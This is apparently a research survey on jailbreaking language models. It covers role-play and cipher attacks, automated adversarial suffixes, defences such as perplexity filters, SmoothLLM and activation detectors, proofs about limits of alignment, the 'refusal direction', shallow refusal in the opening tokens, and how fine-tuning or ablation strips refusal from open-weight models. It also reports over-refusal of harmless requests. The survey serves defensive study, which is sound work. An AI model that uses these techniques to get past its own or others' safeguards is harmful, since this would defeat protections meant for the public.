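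Single attacks of either kind succeeded on a minority of requests, while combinations succeeded on 30 of the 32 requests for GPT-4 and 27 for Claude. To check that the attacks were not tailored to those requests, the researchers had GPT-4 write 317 new ones that both models refused when asked directly. The best combinations succeeded on 93% of these for GPT-4 and 89% for Claude. The researchers labelled the answers by hand but did not grade their accuracy, so these figures measure how often refusal failed, not how useful the answers were.

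Claude refused every request inside a role-play prompt. It also refused a harmless request in the same kind of prompt, much as GPT-3.5 later refused to add 1 and 1. Both results are consistent with a safeguard trained on a known kind of prompt. In Claude's case, the safeguard did not protect against the encoded requests.

Both explanations can fit the same attack. Role-play, for example, may succeed because playing a part competes with refusing, or because the refusal examples contained too little role-play. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no access to the training data or parameters of GPT-4 or Claude, and they call their confirmation of the explanations indirect. Later researchers have looked for more direct evidence in models' activations.

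Others have since divided the causes more finely. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts failures by which domains of language each stage of training covered. Zhou, Sun and Meng, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, sort 43 published attacks by the weakness they exploit. Their category of unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution", inputs corresponds to mismatched generalisation. They split Wei and colleagues' category of competing objectives into the pull of familiar human behaviour and the tendency to continue an answer once it has begun. They also add that a harmful request can get less of the model's attention in a long or cluttered prompt, a weakness the 2023 account did not include.

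### Do safeguards have to be as capable as the model?

Wei and colleagues concluded from the encoding results that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they call "safety-capability parity". If a small classifier screens requests for a large model, it cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones when they are in an encoding it cannot decode. As models improve, they learn more encodings, and a fixed classifier falls further behind.

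The argument is persuasive but slightly too strong, because a classifier can block everything it cannot read. This would also block harmless requests, and how many depends on who uses the service. Programmers often paste encoded data into a chat for innocent reasons, and speakers of rare languages need the service as much as anyone else. So a weaker safeguard can be safe, but probably not without inconveniencing some users.

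Similar ability does not guarantee the right coverage either. *SoK* reports tests of two defences on an open-weight Llama model with 8 billion parameters. One was Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier from Meta, and the other was a detector that reads the protected model's own activations.

| Attack | Successes removed by Llama Guard | Successes removed by the activation detector |
|---|---|---|
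| Ciphers | 22% | 100% |
| Translation into other languages | 72% | 49% |

The detector has an obvious advantage on ciphers, because the protected model has already worked out what the text means. But the detector did worse than Llama Guard on translated requests, even though the protected model understood those too. A safeguard seems to need training that covers an input as well as the ability to understand it, and matching the protected model's ability provides only the understanding.

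### Jailbreaks as adversarial examples

People had to invent role-play and encoding attacks by hand. In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a program could produce jailbreaks automatically. This connected jailbreaks to adversarial examples, which researchers had been studying in image recognition for about a decade. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model fail, such as a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier mislabel it.

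Finding adversarial images takes little compute because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so a program can calculate which changes move the model towards a wrong answer. Text is harder to search because it consists of separate tokens, with nothing in between. Earlier automated searches had mostly failed against models trained to refuse.

Zou and colleagues left the user's harmful request unchanged and used a program to search for added text that made a compliant answer more probable. The search needed access to a model's parameters to run efficiently, so the researchers ran it on open-weight models. On Vicuna, the attack produced harmful behaviour for 99 of 100 test requests. The added text was usually gibberish to a human reader.

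They then searched for text that worked for many requests and on several open-weight models at once. They tried this text on closed models whose parameters they had never seen, and it succeeded on up to 84% of requests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% with PaLM 2, and 2.1% with Claude. An attacker could thus prepare a jailbreak on a downloaded model and use it on a commercial one.

The attack probably transferred in part because the search covered several models. Text that exploits a quirk of one model tends to fail on others, so the search kept text that exploits something the models share. Models have much in common because developers train them on overlapping text and in similar ways. Zou and colleagues also point out that Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which may be why the attack transferred so well to OpenAI's models. The low success rate against Claude fits this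 explanation, but Anthropic's safeguards may simply have been better against this kind of text.

How well a jailbreak transfers between models also depends on the type of attack. *SoK* describes a test in which researchers prepared prompts on four models and tried them on three others. Prompts from an automated search succeeded 43% of the time on the new models, and cipher prompts only 4%. One plausible reason is that a cipher works only if the new model can read it, whereas every language model tends to continue an answer it has started.

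The comparison with adversarial images is limited because a jailbreak gets a model to use an ability it has, rather than making it commit an error. Attackers also usually want changes to an image to be invisible, but a jailbreak doesn't have to be hidden, so its text can include anything that fits in the prompt. However, searching for attacks on text took far more computation. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) estimated that it took 100,000 to a million times as much as for image models. This left some hope that defences that had failed for images would work for text.

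### Filtering out gibberish

The gibberish suggested an easy defence. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

$$\mathrm{ppl}(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave each token after seeing the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Now suppose a request has 40 such tokens, followed by 20 tokens of gibberish with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each. The perplexity of the whole is about 159, and a filter with a limit of 100 would block it. In a message with 400 ordinary tokens, the same gibberish gives a perplexity of only about 27. For this reason Jain and colleagues also tested a filter that checks each short stretch of a message separately.

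They set the limit just high enough to let through every plain harmful request in their test set, so that the filter would react only to the added text. It caught nearly all the machine-made prompts, but it also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions when judging whole messages and 9% when judging short stretches. Blocking that many harmless requests would be unacceptable in a public service, and the researchers suggest using the filter to choose which messages need a closer check.

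The researchers then made the attack adaptive, designing it with the filter in mind. The search now had to find text that was both effective and unsurprising. Its results could nearly always get past the filter for whole messages, but only about a fifth got past the filter for short stretches. With shorter additions, about a third got through. When the researchers pushed harder for natural-sounding text, the attack stopped working. For images, they would have expected an adaptive attack to meet both demands easily.

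The result depended on the search programs of 2023, as the researchers acknowledged. It also does not cover jailbreaks that people write. A DAN prompt consists of fluent English sentences, so perplexity does little to help a filter detect it.

### Altering the input

Machine-made jailbreaks also stopped working after small changes. *SmoothLLM* (2023) reports that inserting random characters equal to 10% of the added text, or overwriting a continuous stretch of the same size, cut the attack's success rate below 1%. The defence built on this finding makes several copies of each prompt, randomly alters characters in each copy, and combines the model's responses.

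Suppose SmoothLLM makes five altered copies of a prompt and the majority decides. If a jailbreak has a 10% chance of working on each copy, independently of the others, it works on three or more less than 1% of the time. But if the chance is 70%, it works on three or more about 84% of the time, so the vote makes the attack more likely to succeed than a single altered copy would. The defence therefore relies on jailbreaks being fragile, and those that people write for others to copy may not be. When Shen and colleagues introduced typing errors into role-play prompts, some of the altered versions worked better than the originals against OpenAI's safeguard. This doesn't quite test SmoothLLM, because it alters prompts at random, while an attacker keeps the alterations that help.

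According to *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025), SmoothLLM had some resistance to two adaptive attacks that its designers tried. Such tests are weak evidence, since people who have just built a defence have little reason to spend months breaking it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried to correct for this. They adapted their attacks to each of 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most with reported attack success rates near zero, using several kinds of automated search and a public competition with more than 500 participants. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. One defence added a carefully optimised safety instruction to every prompt, and the attacks beat it up to 98% of the time. One successful prompt presented the request as research for a thriller, a disguise much like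 those of 2022.

Nasr and colleagues also found that gradient-based search, which works well on images, was still unreliable for text, and that skilled people routinely outperformed automated attacks. They gave their attackers a large computing budget and tested each defence alone, whereas a company can also close an account when it notices thousands of failed attempts. The results therefore show that these defences can be broken, but not how hard it would be to break a whole service.

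### A proof that prompts can undo alignment

If every defence so far has fallen, perhaps none can succeed. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a version of this under certain assumptions. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$P(s) = \alpha\,P_{\mathrm{bad}}(s) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\mathrm{good}}(s).$$

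Here $P(s)$ is the probability of a text $s$, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before anyone has written a prompt. Training makes $\alpha$ small. After the prompt $s$, the odds that the bad component produces the next sentence are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_{\mathrm{bad}}(s)}{P_{\mathrm{good}}(s)}.$$

A prompt that would be much more typical of the bad component thus shifts the model towards it. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, with the prompt as evidence about which component is writing. Suppose each further sentence of such a prompt multiplies the odds by at least $e^{d}$ on average. The odds then grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, and a small $\alpha$ only delays the change. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of

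$$n = \frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences brings the model's behaviour within $\varepsilon$ of the bad component's. They measure behaviour with a score from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good.

With $d = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, six sentences are enough if the bad component has a weight of one in a million. If better training reduces the weight to one in a trillion, the number rises only to eleven. In an experiment on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, about three sentences shifted the model from agreeable to disagreeable answers. A protective system prompt delayed the shift by about one sentence.

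Refusal training might even help the attacker. The researchers estimated that $d$ was about five times larger in the trained Llama model than in its base model. They conjecture that training may make bad behaviour rarer but also set it further apart from good behaviour, which would make it easier to elicit with a prompt.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem applies only when $\alpha$ is above zero. The usual training objective more or less guarantees this, because its optimum never reduces any of the starting model's probabilities to zero.

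A more doubtful assumption is that the two components remain distinguishable, so that bad text keeps favouring the bad component however long the prompt gets. But well-behaved assistants also encounter malicious users. A good component trained on such conversations would predict both the user's bad text and the assistant's refusal, so the user's words would be poor evidence that the assistant is badly behaved. Models receive markers that separate the user's text from their own, so they could in principle learn this distinction. Current models evidently learn it imperfectly, but the proof doesn't rule out a model that learns it better.

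The theorem also assumes that the bad component behaves badly after every possible prompt, and that each sentence has a true score for how good or bad it is. These assumptions seem reasonable for rudeness, but for dangerous knowledge they don't account for where the knowledge comes from. A model that never saw the Calder & Finch recipe in training still gives the right sequence of words some tiny probability, so the theorem may guarantee that some prompt produces it. But that prompt could already contain the recipe, which would make it useless to someone trying to steal it.

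Wolf and colleagues extend the result to several common safeguards. A longer protective system prompt requires a proportionally longer attack. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as good text that the user has to outweigh. If the system generates $k$ answers and shows the best-behaved one, the attack needs only $(\log k)/d$ more sentences, or a little over two for a thousand answers when $d = 3$.

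A system that chooses the best of a thousand answers still shows a bad one if all of them are bad, whereas a separate classifier can withhold the answer. The theorem covers the text that the model produces. A longer prompt does not by itself weaken a classifier that checks only the answer, because the prompt is not part of its input. An attacker could still ask for an answer in a form the classifier fails to recognise, but the theorem does not show that the check must fail. A service can also limit the length of prompts, which the researchers mention as a possible guardrail, but they estimate that an attack needs only a few sentences, which suggests that the limit would have to be impractically short.

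### The same attacks on later models

*SoK*, which is from 2026, compares the attack families on models released between 2023 and 2025. The figures are success rates on a public set of harmful requests:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variants of ready-made jailbreak prompts | 93% | 89% | 56% | 64% | 1% | 9% |
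| Translation into other languages | 69% | 21% | 28% | 13% | 17% | 2% |
| Ciphers | 10% | 40% | 50% | 16% | 43% | 1% |
| Automated search guided by the model's probabilities | 95% | 99% | 95% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Request reworded and placed inside an ordinary task | 83% | 87% | 81% | 27% | 80% | 69% |

Most of the early attacks had stopped working well on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini, but not on every new model. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, came out two years after GPT-3.5 Turbo but was about as easy to attack overall, and easier to attack than a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. This supports the prediction by Wei and colleagues that making models larger would not by itself make them safer.

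Their prediction about encodings was less accurate. Ciphers worked better on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, as one would expect if the older model struggled to read them. But they hardly ever worked on o1-mini, although it is also far more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo. *SoK* attributes o1-mini's resistance partly to training that makes the model reason about safety rules before it answers. New abilities make new attacks possible, but suitable training seems able to prevent at least some of them.

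Disguising a request as part of an ordinary task, such as completing a piece of code, still worked on most of these models, including the two that resisted nearly everything else. This attack both rewords the request and changes its setting. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on the same idea and hypothesizes that techniques a model can resist one at a time may still succeed together, because refusal training has not covered the combination.

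The newest models in the comparison date from 2025, and unlike Nasr and colleagues, the attackers did not adapt their methods to each developer's defences. A low figure therefore shows that a known attack has stopped working, but a determined attacker may still find another. The figures can also overstate how easily attacks succeed against the strongest models of 2026, because requests to those models usually have to get past separate classifiers as well as the model's own training to refuse.

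## 2023 to 2026: where refusal sits inside a model, and why it can be removed

Researchers based their 2023 explanations on comparing prompts with answers. With an open-weight model, they can also read the activations, change them, and see whether the model still refuses. In 2024 they found a single feature of the activations that could switch refusal on and off in many models, though they have since disagreed about how much of refusal it accounts for. Other experiments showed that refusal depends mostly on the first few words of the answer. Both findings help explain why refusal is so easy to remove from an open-weight model.

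### A direction for refusal

While a model processes a token, each of its layers updates a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. The list defines a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers think models represent concepts as directions in this space, so that moving the point in a certain direction makes the model's output funnier, say, or more negative.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction of this kind for refusal. They ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

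$$r = \mu_{\mathrm{harmful}} - \mu_{\mathrm{harmless}}.$$

Averaging cancels most of what varies from one request to the next, such as its subject. Subtracting one average from the other then leaves what consistently separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If a model had only two activations, with averages of (5, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the difference would be (4, 0), so only the first activation would distinguish the two groups.

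The researchers did this for 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. When the researchers suppressed the direction, refusals fell sharply and the models wrote harmful answers. When they added the direction to the activations for 100 harmless requests, the models refused those. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

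Suppressing refusal did little damage to the models' performance on other tasks. For the largest model in each family, scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics rose or fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on a fourth test, of truthfulness, fell by 1 to 3.5 points. That test includes questions on conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where a cautious answer is often the right one. These small side effects are consistent with the view that safety training changes a model only superficially and leaves its underlying abilities in place.

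The system prompt made a large difference for some models. After the intervention, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered 23% of a second set of harmful requests with its default prompt, which stresses safety, and 80% without it. A Qwen model of the same size answered 79% with its system prompt and 75% without it. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave the prompt out, so the 80% figure is the relevant one for Llama.

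### What this proves about cause

Activations can contain information that a model doesn't use. The detector that Bai and colleagues built in 2022 could identify harmful requests from a model's activations, but that didn't show that the model used this information to refuse. Arditi and colleagues tested the effect of changing the activations. When they removed the direction, the models stopped refusing the harmful requests, so the direction was necessary for those refusals. The models also refused harmless requests when the researchers added the direction, so it was sufficient to cause a refusal.

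Neither result shows what the direction represents. Cutting the wire between a smoke detector and its siren silences the alarm, and putting a current through the wire sets it off, but neither shows what the detector responds to. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. They also present it as proof that such a direction exists, so there may be others.

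They used the direction to study one of the gibberish attacks from the year before. In a small Qwen model, harmful requests produced a strong signal along the direction. Adding random text of the same length left the signal strong, while adding the attack text reduced it to about the level of a harmless request. With the attack text added, the parts of the network that normally contributed most to the signal drew on that text and much less on the request. The result covers only one attack text and one model with 1.8 billion parameters, but it connects a prompt-based jailbreak with a change inside the model.

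### How many directions?

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other directions that control refusal. In Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, they found cone-shaped regions of such directions. Each cone was built from up to five directions at right angles to one another, and any mixture of those directions with non-negative weights also controlled refusal. Among the Qwen models, larger ones seemed to support cones with more dimensions.

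Directions at right angles can still depend on each other, because later layers mix them. When the researchers suppressed one, another often weakened in later layers. They therefore required that suppressing either direction leave the other's signal unchanged in every layer. Several directions met this stricter requirement and still affected refusal, though each new one had a weaker effect than the last. In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, suppressing several at once removed more refusals than suppressing one, which suggests that they contribute to refusal in partly different ways.

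A search through thousands of dimensions might find directions that break refusal when someone tampers with them but play no part in normal use. To check, the researchers looked for added text that would weaken one of the independent directions. The text they found got 36% of harmful requests answered, so at least one of the new directions responds to ordinary input. However, the researchers had optimised all the new directions to produce the same kinds of answer, so they may have missed mechanisms that work differently.

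Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) partly reconcile the two results in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions with missing information, and of tasks the model can't do. They then compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The scores were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Two random directions in a space with so many dimensions would score close to 0, so the kinds of refusal overlap considerably but are not the same.

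Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more details. Suppressing directions was more selective. Without the direction for safety refusals, the model stopped refusing on safety grounds but still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

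So someone can easily control refusal from outside through a single direction, although "a single direction" poorly describes how the model produces refusal. For an attacker who has the parameters, the ease of control matters more than how refusal is produced.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that jailbreaks often succeed even though the model still represents the request as harmful, which suggests that the refusal direction doesn't stand for harm. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting markers that follow it. Requests grouped by whether they were harmful at the first point, even when the model refused a harmless request or complied with a harmful one, and by whether the model went on to refuse at the second.

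This gave the researchers a harmfulness direction as well as a refusal direction. Adding either one to a harmless request makes a model refuse, so to tell them apart, the researchers asked the model whether the request could cause harm and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

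The first result is strong evidence that the two directions differ. The second is harder to interpret because "No" is the correct answer but also a way to refuse. In the discussion under their online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers say the refusal direction seems to work by directly producing the words models use to refuse. It could therefore produce a "No" however the model assesses the request.

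Some jailbreaks lowered the model's refusal signal while its harmfulness signal stayed high. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also barely changed the harmfulness signal. A safeguard could therefore read that signal directly. A detector of this kind in a Qwen model caught 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier, caught 18%. *HARC* (2026) instead trains the model so that its harmfulness and refusal directions move together.

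These results extend the idea of mismatched generalisation by suggesting that a model may have learned to recognise harm in many forms but to refuse in only some of them. If so, training on more examples of harmful requests would help mainly by strengthening the link between recognising harm and refusing.

### Do all jailbreaks work the same way?

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) tested whether jailbreaks share a mechanism. The researchers collected 10,800 attempts made with 35 attack methods, ran them on five open-weight models, and trained detectors to predict from the models' activations which attempts would succeed. On new examples of familiar attacks, the detectors were right at least 70% of the time, and more than 80% for three of the models. When the researchers left an attack method out of the training data, accuracy on that method averaged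 below 70% for most models and often fell below chance. The detectors may have learned the wording of particular attacks, so the result doesn't rule out a shared mechanism. But it suggests that detectors trained on known jailbreaks are unlikely to catch new ones reliably.

The study also compared linear and non-linear detectors. A linear detector adds up the activations with fixed weights, which measures how far a point lies along one direction. A non-linear detector can respond to combinations, such as one feature appearing without another. When the researchers trained detectors on one layer and tested them on others, the simplest non-linear kind was at most three percentage points ahead of the linear kind. The main evidence for non-linear features is that changes to the activations shifted the models' behaviour further and more reliably when non-linear detectors guided them.

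If jailbreaks differ this much, it may make more sense to explain them one at a time. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) start with a harmful request that a model refuses and a jailbreak that gets the same request answered. They then replace small, interpretable pieces of the jailbreak's activations with the corresponding pieces from the refused request. At each step, they choose the change they expect to bring the model closest to refusing. In a Llama model, refusal returned after six changes on average. Two earlier methods, adapted to the same task, usually failed to restore it even after 20.

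The short lists show that a successful jailbreak can depend on only a few changes inside the model. The lists may not be the shortest possible, because the method picks one change at a time and doesn't compare every combination. In the early layers, the changes that mattered most were at the words of the request. In the later layers, they were almost all at punctuation and at the formatting markers after the request.

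Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar movement in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*. They used 40 pairs of requests that differed in one key word, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. They copied activations from the harmful request into the harmless one to find where a copy was enough to cause a refusal. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, just after the harmful word. It then weakened, and recovered only partly at the end of the prompt.

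That pattern matters because these models process text from left to right, so text that an attacker adds after a request can't alter the activations already computed for the request. The gibberish that Arditi and colleagues studied weakened the refusal signal at the end of the prompt, but a trace of it should have remained earlier in the prompt. Hu and colleagues built a detector that looks for this trace. It caught more than 85% of the gibberish attacks and 97% of a set of fluent machine-written jailbreaks, with a threshold that flagged 10% of the tricky questions in XSTest.

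An attacker can still put the disguise before the request or rewrite the request altogether, and left-to-right processing protects against neither. The detector was also weak on requests in code or cipher.

### Refusal in the first few words

Refusal also sits in a particular part of the answer, the opening words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that chat models refuse in very uniform language. On 330 harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma opened with the same one or two stock phrases about 96% of the time.

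Whether a model refused depended mostly on how its answer began. The corresponding base models, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 69% and 85% of the requests. When the researchers started the answers with a refusal phrase and let the base models continue, the most effective phrase cut these rates to 2% and 1%. Base models have learned from ordinary writing that text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. A model can therefore look safe in a test after learning only to start its answers to harmful requests with a refusal.

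To see whether trained models had taken this shortcut, the researchers compared each trained model's predictions with those of its base model at each token in a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first $k$ tokens times the probability of the rest given that beginning:

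$$\pi(h\mid x) = \pi(h_{\le k}\mid x)\;\pi(h_{>k}\mid x,\,h_{\le k}).$$

Suppose a base model asked for the Calder & Finch recipe starts to give it 90% of the time, and once it has started, finishes 90% of the time. It gives the whole recipe 81% of the time. If training reduces the chance of starting to 0.1% but doesn't change the chance of finishing, the model gives the whole recipe less than once in a thousand attempts. But if anything gets the model past the opening, it still finishes 90% of the time.

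Several known attacks change how the model's answer begins. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write the start of its answer, and some commercial services have offered this as a feature. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 continued it harmfully in 42% of cases, rising to 57% with 40 tokens. The machine-generated gibberish added to prompts in 2023 has the same effect less directly, because the search that produces it selects text that makes a compliant opening more likely. Sampling many answers with unusual settings can also produce a different opening by chance.

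### Why training stops at the opening

People who write example answers don't start giving harmful instructions and then change their minds, so the supervised examples contain no late refusals. Reinforcement learning could in principle teach the model to refuse partway through an answer. Its optimal policy multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on the reward. If the reward model scores an answer that breaks off and refuses above one that gives the full recipe, the optimal policy would be more likely to break off at any point. In practice, the algorithm learns only from answers that the model generates in training. Once the model nearly always refuses at the start, it hardly ever generates a harmful beginning, so it has little chance to learn to stop after one.

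Qi and colleagues therefore wrote the missing examples, each of which began with part of a harmful answer and switched abruptly to a refusal. They trained Llama 2 further on 256 of these, mixed with ordinary instructions. The success rate of attacks that supply the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer fell from 57% to 4.5%. It fell from 55% to 11% for attacks that use unusual sampling settings, and from 37% to 18% for attacks that use machine-searched text. The model's general answers became only slightly worse, as judged by an automatic comparison with an older model.

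### Decoupled Refusal Training

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) extended this idea in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, after testing two versions of Llama 3 with 800 attack prompts each. When the models refused, they almost always did so within the first five tokens. This was true of 478 of the smaller model's 480 refusals and 441 of the larger model's 443.

Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training, combines two kinds of training. The first, which resembles that of Qi and colleagues, shows the model the beginning of a harmful answer, cut off at a random length, and trains it to continue with a refusal. The second uses a whole harmful answer and trains the model to predict "sorry" as the next word at every position. A 300-token answer gives the model 300 chances to learn to stop, while the first kind of training gives it one. Neither kind trains the model to produce the harmful text.

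The researchers applied this to the 70-billion-parameter base model of Llama 3 and judged the answers to six kinds of attack by hand. The figures are attack success rates:

| Attack | Ordinary refusal training | Harmful beginnings only | Refusal at every position only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request hidden in a code-completion task | 86% | 88% | 28% | 21.5% |
| Request reworded by another model | 76% | 78% | 36% | 24% |
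| Ready-made jailbreak prompts | 41% | 35.5% | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| Ciphers | 51.5% | 21.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Request posed as text to continue | 95% | 25% | 5% | 4% |
| Fluent prompts from an automated search | 74% | 36% | 12% | 2% |

The average fell from 70.6% to 8.8%. Practice with harmful beginnings did nothing against the code-completion attack, where the harm becomes apparent only as the model fills in the code, but practice at every position cut the attack's success by two thirds. Late refusal therefore helps even without a forced opening, because by the middle of an answer the model has more evidence about what the request was for.

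The method reduced the average from 34.9% to 2.2% on Meta's finished chat version of Llama 3, which had already gone through extensive safety training. It also made the model slightly less helpful, lowering its average score on three tests from 89.3 to 87.0.

Over-refusal was a larger problem. On XSTest, the version trained from the base model refused 64% of the harmless questions, compared with 18.8% after ordinary training. Adding 200 borderline examples to the training data reduced this to 18% but raised the average attack success rate to 13.2%. The researchers took those examples from XSTest and measured the 18% on the rest of it, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of harmless questions. They also tried one adaptive attack, in which the answer opened with an apology before offering the forbidden help. It never worked, but a single fixed attack is weak evidence about what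 a persistent attacker could do.

### How deep can refusal go?

Qi and colleagues used harmful beginnings of at most 100 tokens in their experiment. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer ones. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, an ordinary Gemma 2 model almost never refused to continue. A version trained with the method Qi and colleagues proposed refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted short beginnings well but refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens. Deeper training seems to move the point of failure further into the answer without removing it.

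Presenting the training examples in stages may help. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), this suppressed harmful tokens across the whole answer about three times as strongly as standard training did. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, the suppression was still 2.7 times as strong.

Zhang and colleagues instead check the answer while the model is writing it. The system periodically copies the unfinished text and inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Refusal training teaches the model to either refuse or comply at this marker, so inserting it again can trigger a refusal based on everything written so far. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 tokens. A simple linear detector that reads the activations at the inserted marker stopped nearly all harmful answers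 in the open-weight models, up to 2,500 tokens into the answer.

The detector's success fits the finding that models can represent harm without refusing. Information about the harm was present in the model throughout and became clearer as the harmful answer got longer, but the model kept writing. However, such a detector is part of the software around the model, so, like a classifier, it protects only models that a company runs itself.

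### Losing refusal through further training

Owners of an open-weight model don't need to disguise their requests at all, because they can train the refusal away. Qi and colleagues measured how much refusal two chat models lost when they trained them further on different kinds of data. They also tested a protected form of training that holds the model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer close to their original values. The figures are the shares of harmful requests answered:

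| Further training on | Llama 2 | Llama 2, protected | Gemma | Gemma, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5% | – | 1.8% | – |
| A small set of harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples removed most refusals from both Llama 2 and Gemma. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened Llama 2's refusals. A business that adapts a model to summarise its meetings could therefore lose some of the model's refusals without noticing. Gemma barely changed when trained on the same harmless data, so this accidental loss depends on the model and the task.

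Refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, which helps explain why further training can remove refusal so quickly. When the researchers trained a model on harmful examples, its predictions changed most for those same tokens. Harmless examples may have a similar effect, since nearly all of them show the model starting to help immediately. Further evidence comes from the protected training, which limited changes to the first few tokens and preserved most refusals. In most cases, the models still learned the harmless tasks about as well.

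The protection helps a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on the company's own servers. It doesn't stop someone who has downloaded the parameters, because they can train the model without it.

### Making a model resist tampering

Developers of open-weight models can respond in two broad ways. They can train the finished model to make its safeguards harder to undo with further training, or they can keep dangerous material out of the training data from the start.

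Tamper-resistant training hasn't held up well. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that further training could consistently undo existing methods within several hundred steps at most. They left one prominent method out of their own comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because others had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. They did test circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, and a variant that also disturbs the model's activations during training to provoke the unwanted behaviour. Their filtered models easily outlasted models trained with either method.

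Filtering also took little computation in this experiment. The more selective version had two stages. The first kept any document that contained fewer than two terms from a list, which was roughly 91% of them. A small language model then classified the rest, so that a harmless biology article wouldn't be removed just for mentioning pathogens. This second stage took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. But a developer has to filter before the main training, and if the filter misses something, fixing it properly means training again from the start.

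The researchers also found that the two approaches complement each other. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model gave some protection when someone put the missing information in the prompt. But no combination they tested withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the missing information.

Filtering training data suits knowledge that is rare and fairly separate from everything else, such as details about particular pathogens. A skill that draws on common knowledge is harder to filter out. For example, attackers and defenders look for the same flaws in software, so removing all the relevant text would make the model a worse programming assistant.

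### Kimi K3.1 Pro

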